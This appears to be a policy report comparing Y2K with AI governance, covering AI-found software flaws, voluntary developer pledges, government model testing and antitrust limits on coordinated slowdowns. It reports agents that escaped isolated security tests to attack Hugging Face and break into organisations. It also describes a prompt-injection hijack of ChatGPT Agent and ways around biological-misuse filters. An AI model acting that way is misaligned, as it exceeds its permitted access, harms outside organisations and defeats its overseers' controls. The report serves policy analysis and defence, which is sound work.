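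The 2035 deadline for replacing old encryption puts less pressure on organisations than Y2K did. In 1999 executives knew that the date would not move and that everyone would see the result. An organisation that misses the 2035 deadline may notice nothing, and it may never find out if someone reads its old messages. Outsiders can scan a public website to see whether it offers the new encryption, but they cannot see the old encryption inside a factory's control system or a company's archive. Governments that want to find it there will have to ask for inventories or inspect the systems and archives.

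### Flaws that AI models find

For most of the history of software security, experts needed a lot of time to find a serious flaw. AI models have made finding flaws much faster, but the later stages of a repair still depend largely on people. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tried to address this gap by rewarding tools that wrote repairs as well as finding flaws.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. The company held the model back from general release and started Project Glasswing, which gave Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and others access to the model so that they could repair important software first. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026).

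Some of the companies that used the model on their own code got results quickly. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Mozilla patched 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser. Like an airline in CAST, Mozilla controls most of the stages itself, because it employs the people who write Firefox and can send updates straight to its users.

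Progress was much slower in open-source projects, which Anthropic does not control. Anthropic keeps a public count, and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded an early version of it. The May figure for possible flaws comes from Help Net Security, and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

| | Late May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
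|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 6 percent of the reported flaws by May and 12 percent by November. In a little over five months, they patched 532 flaws and received almost 3,500 new reports. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the existing reports, even if no more arrived. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many of the reports were recent and some will turn out to be wrong.

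People have to check a possible flaw before anyone can fix it. By November, six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the model's findings and judged 94 percent of them real. But Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without this check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, reviewed 25 of the 34 reports he received and decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He had yet to assess the other nine. Curl is only one of 680 projects, but its case shows how quickly unchecked reports can use up a volunteer's time. Some maintainers have reportedly asked Anthropic to slow down.

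VulnCheck, a company that sells information on software flaws, counted only 217 fixes in November, against Anthropic's 629. It used a second Anthropic record, a ledger of individual findings, which can be months out of date. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted that Anthropic had not updated it between 22 May and early September. VulnCheck had also traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, and publication usually comes with a fix, so 217 is probably too low. Anthropic's figure may be right, but outsiders cannot yet check each case.

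The ledger also marks about 1,650 findings as duplicates, which VulnCheck treats as a sign of failure. The duplicates are also evidence of how much the project added, because a duplicate is often a flaw that somebody else would have reported anyway. Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published flaws. That could be because the repairs came in time or because most of the flaws were of little use to attackers.

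Governments contributed little to these early repairs. On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, the intelligence partners known as the Five Eyes, warned that AI would transform cyber attacks and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) asks executives to do five things:

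- connect fewer systems to the outside
- install patches faster
- deal with software that no longer gets updates
- limit who can reach important systems
- rehearse for a breach

The agencies admitted that none of this advice was new. This warning from six senior officials may get a board's attention, as the Senate's letters did before 2000, but it came with no money for maintainers. Unlike CISA's ransomware warnings, it also did not identify which machines owners needed to fix.

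The United States has gone further with Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House launched on 14 July under an executive order of 2 June. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* explains that the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the defence department run it with companies that volunteer. It coordinates repairs but does not order anyone to make them, and at the launch the administration had not decided who would manage it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

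In August CISA began using Gold Eagle to collect reports of flaws, verify them and remove duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. This is useful because many of Anthropic's findings were duplicates and maintainers spend a lot of time on bad reports. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Gold Eagle depends on the 2015 information-sharing Act, according to business groups that support it, and would be at risk if Congress let the Act expire in December.

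The White House said in July that Gold Eagle was already helping to deploy patches, according to Mondaq's *White House Launches “GOLD EAGLE” AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. Neither the White House nor CISA seems to have published a number of confirmed fixes, so Anthropic's count of 629 is still the best available for open-source software. That figure includes only patches that maintainers have released, and Anthropic warns that users may not have widely installed them. CISA already rescans devices after its ransomware warnings and could do the same for a sample of these flaws. It would have to look for internet-facing programs, and a scan would miss copies buried inside other products, as many copies of Log4j were.

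## What have governments arranged with AI developers?

In Project Glasswing and Gold Eagle, AI models help find faults in other people's software. The models can also be dangerous, for example by helping someone make a weapon or by breaking into computers that nobody told them to attack. Governments have mostly dealt with these dangers by agreement with developers. They have collected public promises, tested models that developers lent them, and funded research jointly with the companies.

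### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted eight commitments that the White House had set out in a three-page document. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe what they promised:

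- to have people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, which is known as red-teaming
- to share information about risks with governments and one another
- to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- to reward outsiders who report flaws
- to develop ways of marking or tracing sound and images made with AI
- to publish what their models can and cannot do
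- to study risks to society
- to apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer

The companies said they would keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Nobody had the job of checking, and a company that broke a promise faced no penalty.

The July version covered only models more powerful than any already on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company behind its rivals could therefore have signed and then released a new model that the promises did not cover. In September the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own best model.

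### Did the companies keep their promises?

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using phrases from the commitments. One was whether the company limits access to model weights to staff who need it. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it was doing what the question described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 answers. The whole team then settled the rest.

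The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, and Apple scored lowest, at 13. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with the lowest of the eight averages. This is a serious gap, because a thief who copies the weights has the whole model and can remove its safeguards. The paper gives the average as both 17 and 23 percent, because Palantir gets no points in the text but full marks in the table.

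A company could score low and still have kept its commitments, because only one of the eight, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Security teams also have good reason not to describe their defences, so some of the zeros must come from companies not disclosing what they did. At least ten companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but several of them mostly do not develop models and so had few weights to protect.

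The method also made some scores too high. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-made sound and images, but half of them got the points even though they made no models that produce either. Leaving out the four questions on this commitment would lower the overall average from 53 to about 47 percent.

Vague promises were hard to score. For example, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children". Meta got that point for partnering with two child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse. The researchers gave credit for such steps because the White House had never defined what would be enough.

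The scores are even weaker evidence of whether the pledge changed what companies did. All 16 companies published what their models could do, but companies have a commercial reason to do that without a pledge. The early signatories may have scored higher because they were already doing more of what the commitments described, as the researchers also suspect. Researchers could test the pledge's effect by using the same 30 questions to score documents from the year before July 2023 and developers that did not sign, such as xAI and the French company Mistral. If the signatories improved faster than the others after signing, some of that improvement could be attributed to the pledge, although some of the selection effect would remain.

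### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 Britain and South Korea hosted a summit on AI in Seoul, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models. The signatories came from more countries than those of the White House pledge, and included Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China.

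The two host governments announced the text. Each company promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks, including the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model it could not keep below that level. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

This is more specific than most of the 2023 commitments, and outsiders can at least check whether a framework exists. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies in 2025. But each company sets its own limit and judges whether a model has reached it, so a company with a high limit can keep its promise while taking more risk than a competitor with a low one. A company that breaks its promise faces no penalty beyond bad publicity.

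### What the agent incidents changed

The earlier pledges mainly covered what people might do with a model after its release. In July 2026, models caused harm while their developers were still testing them. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were in a security test that was supposed to be isolated from the outside world. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

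The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, covers training as well as deployment. A check just before release would have come too late to stop the attacks that happened during testing. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's text. The companies promise to monitor their models' abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats, and to ensure that the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", wording that closely matches what the models had done during the tests.

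Monitoring is the first of four layers of control. In the second, an internal team at each company checks that the monitoring works. In the third, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently. In the fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, although both had signed the two earlier pledges, and Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder came to the White House lunch where the others agreed to it.

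Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta and a signatory, wrote the first draft of Trump's AI industry pledge. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation between him and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg circulated the draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and administration officials helped to shape it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The process took about a week.

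NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) reports that the two men had been discussing concerns about AI regulation. That fits Segerson and Miceli's model, in which firms promise more when they expect a law. But Trump has described the Accord as a form of "self-policing", which suggests that the companies had little to fear from his administration. They may have been more worried about Congress, the states or the next president. The signatories left room for a law, agreeing in the Accord that "it may make sense to codify these steps".

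Companies that draft their own pledge know which controls are practical, but they are also likely to promise things they already do. Large developers were already testing their own models, so the first layer probably required little new work. The outside auditor and the board committee are more likely to make a difference.

### What has followed the Accord

The Accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. At first it had no timetable either. Companies and members of the administration's AI task force agreed some dates on 3 December, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

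| By | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed the internal team and hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a process for putting its internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

Outsiders will be able to check some of these steps, such as whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of the year. The date for the board committee is less firm, because the companies said only that they "will aim to" meet it.

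Hiring an auditor will be weak evidence that the audit is good. The government does not appoint the auditors, and the companies have not agreed on one method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. One auditor might read a company's written procedures while another tries to make its models escape from a test environment, and both could report that the controls work. Assessors in Britain's Y2K programme could also choose their methods, but they had to meet a common benchmark and the results were public. Under the Accord, the auditor's report goes to the company's own board.

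The companies promised to meet to agree on standards and best practices, which could fill part of this gap. Officials and developers also had a chance at the December meeting to discuss AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, which could weaken the encryption protecting banks and government data. The White House said the companies and the task force had repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

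On 4 October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the Accord's last deadline. By then officials will know which companies met the deadlines, but they may have little evidence about whether the controls work.

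### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026 King Charles invited AI executives to Dumfries House in Scotland. Huang and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind attended, along with senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, continued the discussions in private and wrote ten principles for AI development with help from companies, officials and academics, according to Kommersant's *Nvidia, Google и Microsoft согласовали десять принципов развития ИИ*. The foundation published them on 4 December, when the king held a reception at Buckingham Palace.

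The principles are much more general than the Accord. For example, AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", and humans must always stay in control, as Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports. Others concern the environment, education, and sharing the benefits and burdens of AI fairly. The foundation does not intend them as a system of regulation, according to Boursorama's *Le roi Charles dévoile des principes d'IA "centrés sur l'humain"*. Nobody has arranged to audit companies against the principles, and they are so broad that such an audit would be hard to fail.

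The principles that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft have already accepted may be most useful in diplomacy. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants G20 leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI in Manchester that November. The principles could give negotiators a starting point, but negotiators would still have to decide harder matters, such as who inspects the companies and what happens to one that fails.

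### Lending models to government testers

A government that tests a model itself does not have to rely on the developer's account of it. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI became the first companies to sign testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of NIST, the standards institute that chose the replacement encryption methods. Because of these agreements, Wang and colleagues gave only Anthropic and OpenAI the point for sharing information with government.

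On 5 May 2026 CAISI added security testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* explains that CAISI had also renegotiated its first two agreements to match the new administration's priorities.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements under which developers give CAISI their models before public release, and CAISI can keep testing them afterward. Specialists from other parts of government may take part through a task force that CAISI convenes, and they can test in classified environments. Their involvement matters because an official who knows how a particular weapon works can ask a model better questions than the developer's staff can, and may not be allowed to share those questions with them.

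Developers often give testers a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. If a tester asks the ordinary version how to make a nerve agent and it refuses, the tester learns that the safeguard worked that time, but not what an attacker who got past it could get out of the model. Testing without safeguards can show this. Testers also need the ordinary version to find out how hard the safeguards are to get past.

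By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. That is about two a month since the first agreements. Like the number of trainees for Britain's bug busters, this total measures how much work was done. It does not show how many dangers the tests revealed or what companies did about them.

NIST is not a regulator, and CAISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model that performs badly in testing. A developer can presumably also stop supplying models, although it would risk a public dispute with a government that is often its customer. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to set up a scheme for examining frontier models before release, but Crowell & Moring note that it is also voluntary.

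Developers have not joined the same arrangements:

| Developer | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, first signatories | CAISI testing, as of May 2026 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | yes | yes | no | no |
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Meta | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Nvidia | yes | no | no | yes |
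| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| xAI | no | yes | yes | yes |

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear in every column. Meta signed all three pledges, and its chief executive drafted one of them, but NIST did not name it as a testing partner. Microsoft did not join the Accord but agreed to let government staff test its models, arguably a more demanding commitment. A pledge's list of signatories is therefore a poor guide to which developers the government can examine.

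### Britain's access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work, also without a legal right to access models. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, several leading developers agreed that governments should test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the large American laboratories had not yet given the institute pre-release access. None of them faced a penalty. Access improved later in 2024, when the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

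This access is still uneven. In 2026, no organisation outside the United States was able to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, but access to Google's Gemini 4 Argon was confirmed in October.

Britain has a stake in both models, because its companies use American AI and attackers anywhere can use a model against British networks. When AISI cannot test a model, British officials must rely on what the developer or the American government tells them. That may be enough if CAISI shares its results, but CAISI's tests concentrate on American national security, and Britain may have other questions. When access is voluntary, the models an institute doesn't get to test could also be the most dangerous ones, because a developer or its government is likely to be most careful about sharing those.

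### Has testing changed a release?

The clearest public examples are repairs to products. OpenAI described one in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). CAISI staff examined ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can use websites on a user's behalf, and found two previously unknown security flaws. The flaws looked harmless on their own because of other defences, but CAISI combined them with a technique that takes over the agent through text it reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and would have let an attacker pose as the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

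AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways around OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. Some led the company to make engineering changes, and others led it to retrain the filters that detect dangerous requests. Anthropic similarly reported in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that the two institutes had found several weaknesses in its filters, and that one of these weaknesses led it to restructure its defences.

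These cases are fairly good evidence that the tests led to repairs that would not have happened otherwise, because OpenAI could not fix flaws it did not know about. Its own staff or a friendly researcher might have found the flaws later, so the tests may only have brought the repairs forward. But criminals might have found them first, in which case making the repairs a few months earlier would have mattered a great deal.

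The companies wrote both accounts, however, and could choose which findings to mention. A developer can also fix a flaw in a day without losing sales, whereas postponing a model for months because a government tester thinks it too dangerous would cost far more. NIST's announcement mentions no such delay. CAISI could publish, perhaps a year late, how many serious problems it reported, how many the developers fixed before release, and how often they released a model with a problem unfixed. Those totals would make its work easier to judge without showing attackers how to exploit a flaw.

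### Paying for research together

Testing can reveal a danger that nobody knows how to remove. Developers cannot yet guarantee that a model will do what they intend, a problem studied in alignment research. Developers can free ride on one another's alignment research, and AISI's Alignment Project is an attempt to pay for it jointly.

The project began in July 2025 with about £15 million from the British government and partners including Anthropic, Amazon's cloud computing business, charities and a Canadian government institute. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and Microsoft had also joined. That month, AISI announced the first 60 grants, to researchers in eight countries.

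Researchers could apply for between £50,000 and £1 million, and some also got free computing time. Even if the first 60 grants had used the whole fund, they would have averaged only £450,000. That can pay for a small university team for a couple of years, but not for training a frontier model, so academics who need to study one still depend on a developer for access.

AISI chooses the projects with advice from outside experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. OpenAI said its money would pay for more of the projects that AISI had already vetted and would not affect how AISI selected them. This separation matters because a developer that picked the projects might avoid research that could embarrass it, or favour work that mainly helped its own products. It doesn't remove all of the companies' influence, because AISI may want them to contribute again and researchers may hope to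 work for them.

The government said in February that a second round would open in the summer of 2026. The first grants are less than a year old, and a computer science paper can take that long to go from first experiment to publication. Early papers would also be weak evidence that the fund worked. It would be stronger evidence if a developer adopted a method from one of the projects, because the fund aims to make AI systems safer, not just to understand them better.

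As with other subsidies, some of these researchers would have done the same work with money from elsewhere. AISI could estimate how many by following the applicants it only just rejected. The fund probably added little if most of them carried out their projects anyway, and a lot if most gave up or moved to other subjects. This follow-up would cost very little, because AISI already has the applications and the reviewers' scores.

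### Laws behind the voluntary arrangements

In some places developers now face binding rules as well. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, but the Act still applies to those that don't sign. In the United States, Illinois has an audit law for AI developers, while the federal government still relies on the auditors that companies promised to hire under the Accord.

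## Which features of the earlier programmes carry over to advanced AI?

In *Y2K offers lessons for cybersecurity*, Lee reports that John Koskinen, who ran the American Y2K programme, said Y2K had a known date and specific threats, whereas "cybersecurity will be with us forever". Koskinen still thought some of his methods would work for cybersecurity. The government had acted as "a catalyst" for industries that organised their own repairs, and this succeeded because "everybody had an interest in everybody else's success".

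That was true of a bank and its telephone company, but it is less true of two AI developers competing for the same customers. How much less depends on which of three dangers they face: capable models expose flaws in ordinary software faster than people repair them, developers cannot yet reliably control how their own AI systems behave, and competition rewards developers for moving faster than they think safe.

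| Feature | Y2K | Airline safety | Insecure software | Unreliable control | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fix? | Yes | Usually, once the cause is clear | Usually, once someone writes a patch | No | Yes, slowing down |
| Fixed deadline? | Yes | Only a target date | No | No | No |
| Agreement on the danger? | Broad, but not on its size | Yes | Broad | No | No |
| Who bears the loss? | The firm and its customers | The airline and its passengers | Mostly users | Possibly everyone | Possibly everyone |
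| Rivalry over the repair? | Little | Little | Some | Strong | The rivalry is the danger |
| How many firms? | Millions | Dozens of airlines, few manufacturers | Thousands of makers, millions of users | Fewer than 20 leading developers | Fewer than 20 leading developers |
| Can outsiders check success? | Mostly, in January 2000 | Yes, over several years | Partly, by scanning | Not reliably | Partly |

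### Insecure software

When a model finds a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker can write a patch and users can install it. Outsiders can often scan to check whether users have installed it. Of the AI problems, this one is the most like Y2K, and the work is likely to stall at the same stages as earlier repairs.

In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware attack infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, through a flaw experts already knew about. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the British think tank Chatham House, report that the attack locked files at more than a third of Britain's health service trusts and cost the service £92 million. They call it an avoidable crisis with a fairly simple fix. The hospitals needed someone to make sure their computers had the repair, and finding more flaws would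 not have helped them.

Judging by the two-firm model, different owners need different kinds of help. With the figures used earlier, a firm protects itself whatever others do if protection costs less than 180, and needs assurance that its partner will do the same if the cost is between 180 and 200. A hospital that can install a patch for 100 has reason to do so whatever others do, so it mainly needs to know which of its machines are faulty. The volunteer who maintains a free program bears almost none of the loss when it fails, so *L* and both thresholds are close to zero for him. Appeals to his self-interest will not work, so someone has to pay him or do the work for him.

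Koskinen's contrast matters most in deciding how long the help must last. The President's Council could close in 2000, but AI models will keep finding flaws, so a programme for insecure software needs permanent staff and a regular budget. It also lacks a fixed deadline, like 1 January 2000, to make executives pay attention.

### Systems that developers cannot reliably control

In 1999, an American hospital could look up a heart monitor and read what its maker said about the year 2000 date fault. A government could not offer an equivalent for advanced AI today, even if it contacted every developer, because nobody has a version of a frontier model that is guaranteed to behave as intended.

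In the model's terms, protection costs much more than 185 or 230. If it cost 600, neither firm would protect itself even if it were certain that the other would, and a subsidy of 50 would not change that. Research that brought the cost down to 190 would turn this into a coordination problem, which assurance can solve, so money for research has to come before outreach. The calculation also counts only the firms' own losses. If a failure would harm millions of other people, a government might want protection at a price no firm would pay, or might want a system kept switched off until protection exists.

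Shared testing helps in the meantime. If one developer discovers a test setup in which its model tries to break out, its rivals can run the same test on their own models. Sharing the test gives rivals little commercial advantage, since it reveals a danger rather than a method for building a better product. Developers already have a channel for such exchanges in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that three of the founders were using the forum to detect attempts to copy their models.

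Research may struggle to keep up with the systems it studies. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites METR's finding that the length of software task an AI system can complete doubles about every four months. If that continues, models at the end of a one-year project will be able to complete tasks eight times as long as at the start. The Y2K fault, by contrast, stayed the same from 1996 to 1999 while programmers repaired it.

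The small number of developers also helps less than it seems to. Suppose that if one developer lost control of a system, each of the others would be as likely to suffer as the developer itself, so that *q* and *p* are both 0.2. With two developers, the lower threshold is then 160. With six, it falls to about 66 (200 × 0.8⁵) for a developer that expects none of the other five to act. If protection costs 185, a single unprotected rival means it is not worth buying for any of the others, so convening five of the six would not be enough.

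The people in charge also disagree about whether there is a danger. Koskinen could ask governors and company presidents to raise Y2K at every staff meeting, and few of them told him the problem was imaginary. President Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The matter is hard to settle with evidence, because a model that passes every test might still fail in a situation that nobody tested.

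### Competition to move faster

Slowing down is technically easy, since a developer can stop a training run today. The difficulty is that its competitors may keep going. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause their training runs for six months, and tens of thousands of people signed it. As Felstead points out, no laboratory paused, and none could be confident that the others would.

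Even confidence might not have been enough. Suppose holding back costs a firm 185, and a firm that races while its rival holds back takes business worth 100 from the rival. The other figures stay the same.

| Situation | Expected cost to this firm |
|---|---|
| Both hold back | 185 |
| Only this firm holds back | 385 |
| Only the rival holds back | 100 |
| Both race | 280 |

If the rival holds back, this firm still saves 85 by racing, so it would race even if the rival's promise were perfectly credible. The possible gain in business lowers the two thresholds from 180 and 200 to 80 and 100. Assurance could therefore secure a precaution that costs 90, such as a few extra weeks of testing, but not a long pause that costs 185.

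Both firms would nevertheless be better off if both held back. The 100 only moves from one firm to the other, so it cancels out when both do the same. Each firm gains 95 from a rule that binds both, and a penalty above 105 would make each comply regardless of what the other did. A subsidy of the same size would work in theory, but the government would be paying some of the world's richest companies not to take one another's customers, and each would have a reason to exaggerate what it was giving up.

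Persuasion could still work by changing a firm's beliefs about itself. Each laboratory may think it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. In the model, this means it underestimates its own *p*. If a firm raised its estimate from 0.2 to 0.4, the thresholds would rise to 260 and 300, and it would hold back at a cost of 185 even if its rival raced. OpenAI's conduct after its agents attacked Hugging Face is consistent with this. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that the company paused some training and slowed other development without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI may also have been worried about its reputation or lawsuits.

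Outside evaluators can therefore do more than reassure rivals. If they find a serious weakness, they can show a company that it is less safe than it thought before the weakness causes an accident. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that developers give evaluators such as METR permanent access similar to an employee's.

### May developers agree on safety, or on pace?

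American competition law treats an agreement to share news of dangerous flaws very differently from an agreement to pause development. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few standard kinds outright ("per se"), such as agreements to limit output, without hearing the firms' reasons. Sharing news of a flaw would normally come under the rule of reason, but a joint promise to stop developing and releasing products looks a lot like a limit on output.

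Felstead shows that the risk depends on how developers design a pause. He uses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which testers examine each model for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, other developers pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control.

- If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
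- If each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
- If the developers sign a formal agreement with one another, a court might condemn it outright.

The features that would make a pause hold, such as inspection and penalties for leaving, are also good evidence that competitors made an agreement. Safety may not be an accepted defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that bidding on price would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on people outside any transaction. But a company that relied on this argument would risk years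 of litigation and triple damages.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow its progress, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed the first lawsuit, as The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reports. The subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself, but say that a joint slowdown makes their subscriptions worth less. Although the suit does not prove that an illegal agreement exists, it shows that friendly regulators could not fully protect the companies, because private plaintiffs can sue too.

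Officials have mostly said that developers can cooperate on safety under existing law, according to statements collected in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning the combination would keep new competitors out. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, said genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

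Woodward also pointed to a 2014 policy statement in which the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break competition law. A similar statement for AI could cover incidents, weaknesses in models and methods of defence. Extending it to release dates or the pace of training would be much harder, because the companies compete on both.

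Companies still lack written guidance on collaborating with competitors. The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines in December 2024 and asked for ideas for new ones in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to include safe harbours for AI safety and cybersecurity. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported the views of unnamed competition experts. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance or prompt official answers to companies that describe a specific plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

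It is unclear how much uncertainty about competition law deters cooperation. An article in Just Security argued that fear of competition law kept American companies from jointly resisting the copying of their models, yet by April 2026 three of them were exchanging information about it. OpenAI has said it needs no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. But Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Both reports can be true if companies can lawfully discuss safety but probably can't lawfully agree on the pace of development.

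### Is the 1998 disclosure law a precedent?

The Y2K disclosure law let competitors exchange test results and work on repairs together, and protected good-faith statements about readiness. A similar law would work well for insecure software. It would also suit shared tests of AI systems, since a developer that tells others about a dangerous failure may give a future plaintiff evidence against it.

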